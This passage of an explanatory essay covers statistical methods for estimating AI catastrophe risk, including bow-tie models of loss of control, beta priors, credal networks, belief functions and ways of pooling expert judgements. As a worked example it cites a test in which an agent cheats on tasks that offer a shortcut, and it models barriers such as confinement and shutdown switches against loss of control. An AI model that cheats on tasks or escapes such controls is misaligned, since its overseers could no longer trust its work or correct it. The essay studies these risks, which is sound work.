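Many analysts take their probabilities from earlier publications. A model of human loss of control over AI, released in June 2026, gets all of its inputs this way. It is a *bow-tie* model, in which a fault tree of six threats leads to the central event, here the loss of control, and an event tree of six consequences leads away from it. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, such as confinement or shutdown switches. For an AI system that rapidly improves itself, the starting probability is 15% and the three barriers fail with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 45%, so the threat contributes

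0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 1.6%.

Together, the six threats contribute about 12%. A simulation that draws the inputs from ranges around these values gives a median of 12.8% by 2070.

An appendix lists the sources and assumptions behind every input, which is more than many models provide. Readers can therefore check whether the borrowed numbers have kept their original meaning, and often they have not. For example, the 45% is the probability that alignment techniques fail to stop a threat, and one of its sources is Carlsmith's 40% for his third proposition. That proposition is about how hard safe systems are to build, not how often a safety technique fails once a system has started to improve itself. For several other barriers, according to the appendix, the source contains no such figure and the value is an inference.

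One source for the 15% starting probability is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, which already accounts for humanity's efforts to prevent it. Multiplying such an estimate by the chance that the barriers fail counts those efforts twice. Here, the three barriers reduce the figure by a factor of about nine.

Probabilities borrowed from earlier work can also be out of date. Carlsmith's six probabilities date from 2021, and he more than doubled his overall estimate the following year, so he can hardly still hold all six.

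The bow-tie's discussion presents the result as agreeing with published expert estimates, although many of the inputs came from the same literature. The simulation's 90% interval, from 11.3% to 14.4%, is also much too narrow, because the simulation draws each input separately and high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. If the published estimates are all too optimistic or all too pessimistic, the errors will not cancel. In the model's sensitivity analysis, moving all six starting probabilities to their low ends gives 8.2%, and moving them all to their high ends gives 17.9%.

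One of the model's outputs also omits a condition. The model's expected severity is 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. This figure is supposedly for cases in which humans lose control, and its low value is taken as a sign that mitigation works. However, the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% probability of losing control, so 1.85 is an average over all futures, most of which involve no loss of control. If control is lost, the same inputs add up to about 14, which is off the scale because the model sums the scores of consequences that can occur together. Using 1.85 for a node that assumes loss of control would understate the severity by a factor of more than seven.

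The remedy is to copy the original question, including its event, deadline and conditions, along with the number. If the new node represents a different question, the old number can still be one consideration, but somebody has to estimate how much the two probabilities differ and defend that estimate.

### How firmly to hold the number

Good reasons should affect both a prior's value and how quickly new evidence changes it. Jackson and colleagues' idea of treating a judgement as a set of imaginary observations has a standard mathematical form, the *beta distribution*. Beta(*a*, *b*) stands for *a* imaginary events and *b* imaginary non-events, so the prior probability is *a* / (*a* + *b*). To update it, the analyst adds the number of real events to *a* and the number of real non-events to *b*.

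| | Beta(2, 8) | Beta(20, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 20% |
| 90% range | 4% to 43% | 14% to 27% |
| After 1 event in 20 trials | 3/30 = 10% | 21/120 = 17.5% |
| After 10 events in 200 trials | 12/210 = 5.7% | 30/300 = 10% |

The updated figure is a weighted average of the prior and the observed frequency, which is 5% in both lower rows. After 20 trials, the 20% prior has a weight of 10/30 in the first column and 100/120 in the second.

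Few experts can say offhand how many observations their opinion is equivalent to, but it is easier for them to say how many trials in a row without an event would make them halve their estimate. That number is the equivalent number of observations. For example, an expert who would halve a 20% estimate after 10 uneventful trials has a Beta(2, 8) prior.

For a test result, the analyst can work out the number from the uncertainty of the score. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, and a simple random sample with that error would have

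0.041 × 0.959 / 0.017² ≈ 140 runs.

That is how strong the evidence is about Gray Swan's scenarios, but a company's own tasks may be quite different. Its analyst might therefore count each test run as a tenth of an observation, which leaves 14 observations. Suppose the company then audits 20 runs with similar opportunities and finds 3 cheats. The estimate rises only to 5.5% if the test runs count in full, but to 10.5% if each counts as a tenth. The discount is a judgement and needs a reason. It should be steep when the test and the node differ in important ways, because otherwise many irrelevant runs can outweigh a few relevant ones.

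### What to write down

Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to document each risk pathway, including its main steps, the key assumptions and their justifications, the quality and relevance of the evidence, known uncertainties and possible biases, and how much changing a critical assumption would affect the result. Assessors also describe the AI system, its intended uses and its safeguards. It makes sense to keep a similar record for each important probability in a Bayesian network, since two probabilities in the same pathway may rest on very different grounds.

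Their list does not mention the assessor's name or the date, but both belong in the record. Readers can ask a named person what they meant, and consider that person's track record and interests. The date tells them which models and incidents the person could have known about. For the company in the last example, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | In a single run of an ordinary task that offers a shortcut, an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 and working alone cheats, by Gray Swan's criteria |
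| Number | 4% |
| Range and strength | Near 0% to 15%; worth 14 observations |
| Grounds | Score of 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, counted at a tenth because the company's tasks differ from the test's |
| Author | Name and role of the analyst, whose department wants to use the agent |
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| What would change it | 3 or more cheats in the first 20 audited runs (raises it to at least 10.5%); a new version of the model; letting agents see each other's work |

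The analyst should fill in the last row before the audit begins, because once three cheats have turned up, they can easily find reasons not to count one of them.

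## When no single probability can be defended

For some nodes, an analyst will find almost nothing to write beside "Grounds" in such a record. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is true of every estimate of human extinction from AI, and that governments should therefore not base policy on these estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in July 2024.

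### Three possible grounds for a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. One is an *inductive* estimate, which relies on similar past events, as in car insurance. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

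A *deductive* estimate relies on a trusted model. Estimates of asteroid risk come close to this, because thousands of small impacts show how quickly the frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would ruin agriculture. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that might do something similar for AI. Its AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population, and people can at least observe the smaller losses. However, asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics, whereas a small AI accident and a takeover may have quite different causes.

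That leaves *subjective* estimates, which vary widely. In Karger and colleagues' forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the skilled forecasters' median was 0.38%. In *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes from such differences that we can't learn much about the world from the predictions.

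Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, normally a reason to trust one forecaster over another, can't help here. Their example is a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. With one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the rival is worse, and with another, about a trillion.

This argument understates how well forecasts of rare events in general can be tested, because it compares scores over all forecasts. An evaluator could look only at events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If 300 independent events of this kind all failed to happen, that would be good evidence that 1% was too high, since a true rate of 1% would produce this result only 5% of the time. But that evidence would be about the kinds of events tested, which may have little in common with extinction.

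The essay also argues that governments owe citizens a justification when they restrict freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, and that a number reasonable people can reject does not provide one. When the two republished the essay in autumn 2026 as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they support numerical forecasts in general and do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. In a follow-up, AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept calculations of expected costs and benefits for biological risks, so they do not object to the method itself, but they still reject it for AI existential risk because of the inputs.

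### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and would halve the probability of a $100 billion disaster. For a regulator who only wants to minimise expected costs, rejecting it makes sense only if the disaster's probability is below 0.2%. Doing nothing, such as leaving AI development unrestricted, is also a decision. Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's former name. Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

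This is a fair criticism of that claim, but the reply shows only that the regulator has taken a position on whether the probability is above or below 0.2%, and gives no evidence for either side.

Another reply is that a probability does not have to show how much its author knows. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a fair coin with a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. The probability of heads is 50% in both cases, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind that number can ask. But Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most people assume an expert's number comes from an established procedure. Clients would be angry if a financial adviser told them that their portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to guessing.

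A network can correct this impression by showing which entries are guesses. In the four-event network, tests might support the entries for safeguards while nothing comparable supports those for misaligned deployment, a difference that the phrase "a serious risk" would not convey. Even some opponents of headline estimates want this kind of detail. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for careful scrutiny of the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind the numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with an explanation of its method and evidence.

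Showing that an input is weak doesn't make it stronger, though, so this part of the objection still holds. It isn't clear whether the estimates are too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, but it makes it harder to assume that worried forecasters are exaggerating.

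### Sets of probabilities and credal networks

An analyst who can't defend a probability of 40% may still be able to defend a range of 4% to 40%. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of these *imprecise probabilities* in 1991. De Finetti used a single price for both buying and selling a bet, but Walley allowed a different price for each. The *lower probability* is the highest price at which a person would buy a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the *upper probability* is the lowest price at which they would sell one. With this range, the person buys at 4 cents or less, sells at 40 cents or more, and does neither at prices in between.

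Chandler explains that these models represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function obeys the ordinary laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the person updates every function in the set by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.

A *credal network* is a Bayesian network with sets of probabilities, often intervals, in some of its tables. Suppose both entries for D, the deployment of a misaligned system, may lie anywhere from a tenth of their original value up to the full value. D then has a probability of 4% to 40% with competitive pressure and 1% to 10% without it. The other entries stay the same, so the bounds for severe harm are

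lower bound = 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.525%

upper bound = 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.1) = 5.25%.

The result varies by the same factor of ten as the inputs, because severe harm always requires D. If the probabilities of safeguard failure, and of harm when both failures occur, could also be as low as half their original values, the lower bound would fall to 0.13% and the range would span a factor of forty (10 × 2 × 2). In a longer chain of six steps, each uncertain by a factor of two, the result is uncertain by a factor of 64.

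Intervals widen this quickly because each bound is calculated as if all the inputs were wrong in the same direction. Simulations that draw every input separately, like the bow-tie model's, give narrower ranges because many of the errors cancel. The wider range is more credible if one optimistic or pessimistic expert supplied all the inputs.

Credal networks also take more computation. The lowest and highest results occur when each entry is at the top or bottom of its interval, so six uncertain entries give 64 combinations to check and thirty give over a billion. Software can often avoid checking them all, but large networks may still require approximations.

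### Probability bounds and bands

*Probability bounds analysis* can also allow for uncertainty about how events depend on each other. Suppose an analyst accepts the overall probabilities of 25% for D and 30% for S, the failure of safeguards, but does not trust the network's arrows. The two failures might never occur together, or S might occur every time D does. The probability of both is therefore between 0 and 25%, and the probability of severe harm is between 0 and 12.5%. Assuming independence gave 3.75%, and the original network gave 5.25%. A defensible diagram can narrow the range a great deal without better individual estimates.

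For quantities such as financial losses, the method uses a pair of curves called a *probability box*. An analyst might conclude that the chance of losing more than $1 billion is between 5% and 20%, and that the chance of losing more than $10 billion is between 1% and 8%. The drop from the first range to the second reflects how much losses vary, and the width of each range reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the probability.

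Wisakanto and colleagues cite this method as a precedent for placing estimates in bands. Bands are easier to explain than probability boxes, but they lose information. Suppose one band runs from 0.1% to 1% and the next from 1% to 10%. Estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% fall into different bands although they are almost the same. A safeguard that reduces the probability of severe harm from 5.25% to 2.6% roughly halves the risk without changing the band. The range from 0.525% to 5.25% covers parts of both bands, so reporting only one would hide some of the uncertainty. It makes sense to report the final result to readers as a band but keep the original numbers for comparing safeguards.

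### Choosing a safeguard with a range

Suppose a developer can adopt only one of two measures. Better monitoring would halve both probabilities of safeguard failure. An agreement with competitors would reduce the probability of intense pressure from 50% to 30%.

| Measure | Lowest P(H) | Highest P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.53% | 5.25% |
| Better monitoring | 0.26% | 2.63% |
| Agreement with competitors | 0.34% | 3.35% |

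When the analyst uses the same probabilities for both measures, monitoring gives a lower risk than the agreement for every permitted combination, even though their ranges overlap. The ranges overlap because the low end for the agreement and the high end for monitoring assume different probabilities of misaligned deployment, which can't both be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns more generally that lower and upper probabilities leave out information that the full set contains.

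It is harder to decide whether monitoring is worth its price. If severe harm would cost $1 billion, monitoring reduces the expected loss by between $2.6 million and $26 million. That justifies paying $2 million for monitoring but not $30 million. At $12 million, the answer depends on where in the range the reduction falls.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is similar to choosing an option that does well across the whole set. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their longer essay, gives early warning systems and whistleblower protections as examples. Englander reasonably adds in a comment that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

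### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts not only how probable a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever is left after counting the evidence on both sides is ignorance.

Lohn's example is a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The *Belief* in a star, the share of the evidence that supports it, is 1/6. Its *Plausibility*, the share that doesn't rule it out, is 4/6, because all three hidden faces could have stars. The visible faces alone would give a star a probability of 1/3. In general, this probability is the evidence for the event divided by the total evidence for and against it, leaving out ignorance.

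The distinction could clarify some disagreements. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would assign 49.95% to evidence against extinction and 50% to ignorance, while the concerned group would assign 0.15% and 99.8%. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against extinction is. However, nobody asked the groups for these figures, and their stated arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

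Lohn also combines the judgments of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on which rule the analyst uses to combine them. *Dempster's rule* discards contradictions between the experts and rescales the rest, while *Yager's rule* counts contradictions as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
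|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and then found independent evidence against a catastrophe. If they had started at 1%, they would have needed evidence *for* a catastrophe to reach 15% and 20%, and Bayes' rule would give 81%. The method therefore still includes a prior of 50%, and that even split depends on how the analyst divides up the possible outcomes.

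Each tool also has drawbacks. Belief is low for any danger that nobody has studied, and Plausibility is high for almost anything unprecedented, so neither is much use alone for setting priorities. Neither gives a single expected loss to compare with a safeguard's price. Dempster's rule can hide serious conflict between experts, while Yager's can leave a gap between Belief and Plausibility that is too wide to guide a decision. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn instead recommends a kind of averaging that doesn't treat their agreement as additional evidence. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that the new questions may be no easier to answer accurately. The questions are still worth asking, if only because the answers can show a policymaker that an estimate of 25% comes mostly from ignorance.

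### A range or a distribution

A distribution over a probability says which values in a range are more likely, and the analyst needs a reason for that extra information. Suppose the two entries for D rise and fall together between a tenth of their value and the full value. Spreading belief evenly over this range gives severe harm an average probability of 2.9%, while spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale gives 2.1%. The monitoring is worth about $14 million under the first distribution and about $10 million under the second. If it costs $12 million, whether to buy it depends on which distribution the analyst chose, and the analyst may have no grounds for that choice.

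Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Knowing that most of the distribution lies below the average can be useful, but the average is still the overall probability that a single event happens, and expected losses depend on it. A distribution fitted to the spread of experts' opinions can also understate the uncertainty, because experts can agree and still know very little.

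A range can also narrow as data come in, provided the analyst limits how much evidence it takes to shift each prior in the set. Suppose the priors run from 4% to 40% and each is worth ten observations. After 10 events in 100 trials, the range narrows to between 9.5% and 12.7%. If the set also includes priors that no evidence can move, the range may never narrow. A distribution is usually more useful than a range when there are enough data to justify one.

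### Dilation and indecision

Philosophers have two main objections to imprecise probabilities. One is *dilation*, in which learning something widens a range of probabilities. Suppose the probability that a company's safeguards will fail is between 10% and 90%, and somebody has tossed a fair coin out of sight, so the probability of heads is 50%. A reliable informant then reveals that the coin landed heads if the safeguards will fail, and tails if they will work. The probability of heads now equals the probability of failure, so it also lies between 10% and 90%. Critics find it absurd that true and relevant information should make someone less sure about a fair coin, and that they might have reason to avoid such information even if it were free.

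Defenders reply that the new range is appropriate, because the informant has tied the coin to something the person knows very little about. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much wider class of theories than imprecise probability. Before paying for an audit, an analyst can check for dilation by calculating the range that would follow from each possible finding.

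The other objection is that ranges permit bad sequences of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person whose probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse the first bet because the probability could be as high as 80%, then refuse the second because it could be as low as 10%, and so miss a certain gain. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one of the bets.

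One answer is that people who know both bets are coming should judge them together, and taking both is better than refusing both whatever the probability. People who refuse the first bet without knowing about the second don't know that a certain gain is available. Elga objects to judging the bets together because the second bet pays the same whatever the person did earlier, so it is odd for an earlier choice to determine whether they should take it. For safeguards, it is at least sensible to evaluate the whole package before rejecting its parts one at a time.

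The range of probabilities can still leave a single choice undecided, as it does with the $12 million monitoring. A developer could decide by the worst case and buy the monitoring, or require a benefit at every probability in the range and not buy it. If a government wanted to make the monitoring compulsory, Kapoor and Narayanan would probably favour the second rule, because they argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe may prefer the worst-case rule. The two sides can agree on every probability in the range and still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

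## Combining several experts' numbers

So far, the four-event network has used the tables of a single expert. Suppose a second expert accepts the diagram and the probabilities for safeguards and harm, but is a little less worried about competition and much less worried about misalignment. This expert gives intense competitive pressure (R) a probability of 40%, and the deployment of a misaligned system (D) a probability of 4% with pressure and 1% without it. The probability of severe harm is then

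0.5 × (0.4 × 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.43%,

about a twelfth of the first expert's 5.25%. An analyst who needs one number could combine the two experts in at least three ways.

| Method | Probability of severe harm |
|---|---|
| Average the two final answers | 2.84% |
| Average each table entry, then run the network | 2.63% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds of the two final answers | 1.52% |

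The averaged entries are 45% for R, and 22% and 5.5% for D. The last row is calculated from odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the experts' odds are 0.0554 and 0.0043. The square root of their product is 0.0155, which converts back to a probability of 1.52%.

The choice of method can change a decision. In the earlier example of a $1 billion disaster, better monitoring is worth about $14 million if the analyst averages the final answers, but about $8 million with the geometric mean. If the monitoring costs $12 million, the developer should buy it under the first method but not under the second.

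### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Averaging the final answers is an example of *linear pooling*. In general, each expert *i* has a weight *w*, the weights add up to one, and the pooled probability is

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ.

*Logarithmic pooling* instead raises each expert's probability for a state to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to one across all the states. For a yes-or-no event and equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

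Linear pooling gives an outcome the same probability however the analyst divides up the other possibilities. Suppose two experts both give severe harm a 10% chance, but one gives minor harm 80% and no harm 10%, while the other gives minor harm 10% and no harm 80%. The linear pool for severe harm is 10%. The logarithmic pool is 15%, higher than either expert's estimate, because severe harm is the only outcome on which they agree. If the analyst had asked only whether severe harm would occur, the logarithmic pool would also have been 10%.

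Logarithmic pooling has two other advantages, which Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, call "externally Bayesian" and "independence preserving". Externally Bayesian means that the analyst gets the same result by pooling before or after updating on evidence that all the experts interpret in the same way. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if severe harm is coming as if it isn't. The logarithmic pool rises from 1.52% to 5.8% in either order. The linear pool rises to 10.5% if the analyst pools first, but to 9.9% if each expert updates first and the weights stay equal. Independence preserving means that if every expert thinks two quantities are independent, they remain independent in the pool. Linear pooling can make them dependent.

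The logarithmic pool is also more sensitive than the average to very small probabilities. If the second expert had said 0.0043% instead of 0.43%, the average would have fallen only from 2.84% to 2.63%, but the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 1.52% to 0.15%. A single answer of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other experts say. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when estimating the risk of AI catastrophes, because experts' very small probabilities are unreliable.

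The logarithmic rule beat the simple average in two large evaluations of past forecasts. It is a reasonable choice when the experts are skilled forecasters who have all considered much the same evidence. When their tables are rival models of the world, and at most one can be right, the average is easier to defend. An analyst who thinks each model is equally likely to be right should give severe harm a probability of 2.84%.

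### Averaging node by node

Averaging each table entry across experts to get a single network can produce a result that no expert would accept. Suppose harm requires two steps. One expert gives the first step a probability of 90% and the second, if the first happens, 10%. Another expert gives them 10% and 90%. Both experts therefore put the probability of harm at 9%. Averaging their entries gives 50% for each step, which makes the probability of harm 25%.

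The remedy is to run the network once for each expert, using only that expert's answers, and average only the results. The average is then 9%, as it should be when everyone agrees on 9%.

The same principle applies to conditional probabilities. Once the first step has happened, the expert who gave it 90% has predicted better than the expert who gave it 10%, and should get nine times the weight. The pooled probability of the second step is therefore 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, rather than the simple average of 50%. Multiplying this by the pooled 50% for the first step again gives 9%.

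In the four-event network, averaging the entries makes the result too low. The first expert gives higher probabilities both to competitive pressure and to misaligned deployments under pressure, and averaging each entry separately ignores this link. If the analyst weights each expert's entries for D by the probability that expert gave to the condition, the averages become 24% with pressure and 5.1% without it, and the network's result rises from 2.63% to 2.84%.

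Software can do this automatically if the analyst adds a root node representing which expert's tables are right, with an arrow to every node on which the experts differ. If investigators find that a developer has deployed a misaligned system, the first expert's weight rises from 50% to 92%, because that expert gave the discovery a probability of 25% and the second gave it only 2.2%. When different panels cover different parts of the network, the analyst has to combine answers from different people, but can still keep each person's answers within a panel together.

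### Cooke's classical model

An analyst who weights experts equally ignores the possibility that one is much better at this than another. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for weighting experts by their performance, now known as the *classical model*. The experts answer the analyst's questions and also some test questions from their field. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

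The *calibration score* measures how well these statements match the true values. If an expert's statements are accurate, in the long run 5% of the true values will fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. The score is roughly the probability that an accurate expert would, by chance, deviate from these shares at least as much as the expert being scored did. With ten test questions, the best possible result is one value below the range, four in each middle part and one above it, which scores 0.83 (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). An expert with three values below the range, two in each middle part and three above it scores about 0.002.

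An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also uses an *information score*, which is higher for more concentrated distributions. Doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions.

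Suppose the first expert in the running example scores 0.1 for calibration and 2 for information, and the second scores 0.4 and 1. Their products are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second expert gets twice the weight, and the pooled probability of severe harm is

(1/3) × 5.25% + (2/3) × 0.43% = 2.04%.

Calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores vary much less. Good calibration therefore usually counts for more than narrow ranges, and one expert can get all the weight. When the method used separate weights for each question, this happened in 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed.

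### Whether performance weights help

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared performance weights with equal weights across 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They calculated performance weights from about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined distributions on the rest, repeating this for different divisions of the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted distributions had a somewhat lower average calibration score (0.43 against 0.54) but were more informative.

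Earlier evidence was more mixed. When Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time and predicted it from the others, performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, and one expert gives heads a probability of 80% while another gives it 20%, so both have the same weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pool then gives the missing tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. If the analyst leaves out a head instead, the missing head also gets 32%.

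That is a good objection to the earlier test, but Cooke helped write both reviews of his own method, and the comparison scores the pools by the same product of calibration and information that determines the weights. Another check is the size of the errors. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians had a typical error 65% larger than that of the performance-weighted distribution's median, and 46% larger than that of the equally weighted distribution's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

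One of the test questions shows why averaging whole distributions helps. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few high answers pulled it up, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can be even more misleading. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions instead keeps probability in both original ranges. The same problem can arise when analysts average the bounds from an IDEA exercise.

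Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each test question among the panel's members 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would be expected to produce two or three. Experts who do well on some test questions therefore tend to do well on others in the same study, although the results suggest that about a fifth of the panels had no real differences between experts.

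### Test questions for events without precedent

That result helps an analyst of AI risk only if the test questions require the same skill as the network's questions. Hanea and Nane prefer test questions from the same field whose answers will become known shortly after the elicitation, and consider questions from a neighbouring field with known answers a last resort. When experts had to predict how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had not infected before, the test questions were about other pairs of parasites and oysters.

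For a node about AI safeguards, the analyst could ask experts how many attacks will succeed in a test due next month. A comparable question for a permanent loss of control over AI is much harder to find. An expert who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether a company would shut down a profitable system, or whether a government could stop it from spreading.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions in the forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the skilled forecasters and the subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential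 risk. Weighting the participants by short-term accuracy would therefore have done little to settle their disagreement about extinction. This doesn't show that the weights would be useless, because nobody can yet check which beliefs about extinction were right. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to combine experts even without knowing who is best.

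The classical model is also a poor fit for many entries in a Bayesian network, because it is designed for quantities such as the number of successful attacks and these entries are probabilities of single events. Hanea and Nane note that a version for such probabilities exists, but analysts rarely use it and it needs many more test questions than the version for quantities, for which they recommend at least 15. They also cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving ranges tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other, the skill that conditional probability tables require.

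Equal weights are therefore a sensible starting point for a panel on unprecedented AI events. The analyst can then vary the weights to see how much they matter. The probability of severe harm is 2.04% if the first expert gets one third of the weight and 3.64% if that expert gets two thirds, so here the disagreement between the experts matters far more than the choice among plausible weights.

### Carlsmith's reviewers in one model

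Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which asked other researchers to review it and give their own probabilities for his six propositions. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model from the MTAIR project that combines their answers. The model runs in Analytica, the program MTAIR had used for its map. The article also promotes Analytica's free and commercial editions, so its praise for the software may be biased.

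The reviewers' median probability of an existential catastrophe was 9.15%, but their estimates varied widely. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. To represent this spread, the model fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each proposition, draws a value from each of the six distributions, and multiplies the values. About a tenth of the resulting totals are above 17%, and about a twentieth above 27%.

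In another chart in the article, the top tenth of the totals are above 15% and half are below 1%. According to the article, this means that half of experts would put the risk below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the actual reviewers' median of 9.15%. The likely reason is that the model draws the six values independently, so it creates imaginary reviewers who combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about takeover. Real people are often optimistic or pessimistic about several steps at once. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps a probability of 90% and another gives each 30%. Their totals are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If the analyst mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 4.7%, and most of the imaginary experts hold a set of views that neither real expert holds.

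Users of the model can also combine Carlsmith's causal argument with arguments from reference classes. One such argument compares AI to a new species that might displace humans, and another starts from the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. The user estimates the risk these arguments imply and decides how much weight to give them relative to the causal argument. With linear pooling, a causal estimate of 9.15% and a reference-class estimate of 1% combine to 7.1% if the causal argument counts three times as much, and to 5.1% if both count equally. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights.

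Stating these weights openly is useful because critics can then change them. But no track record supports any particular ratio between them. Averaging can also count the same doubt twice. A reviewer may already have lowered an estimate because past predictions of catastrophe failed, and averaging that estimate with one from a separate reference-class argument would apply that doubt again.

### Means, medians and "Dissolving" AI risk

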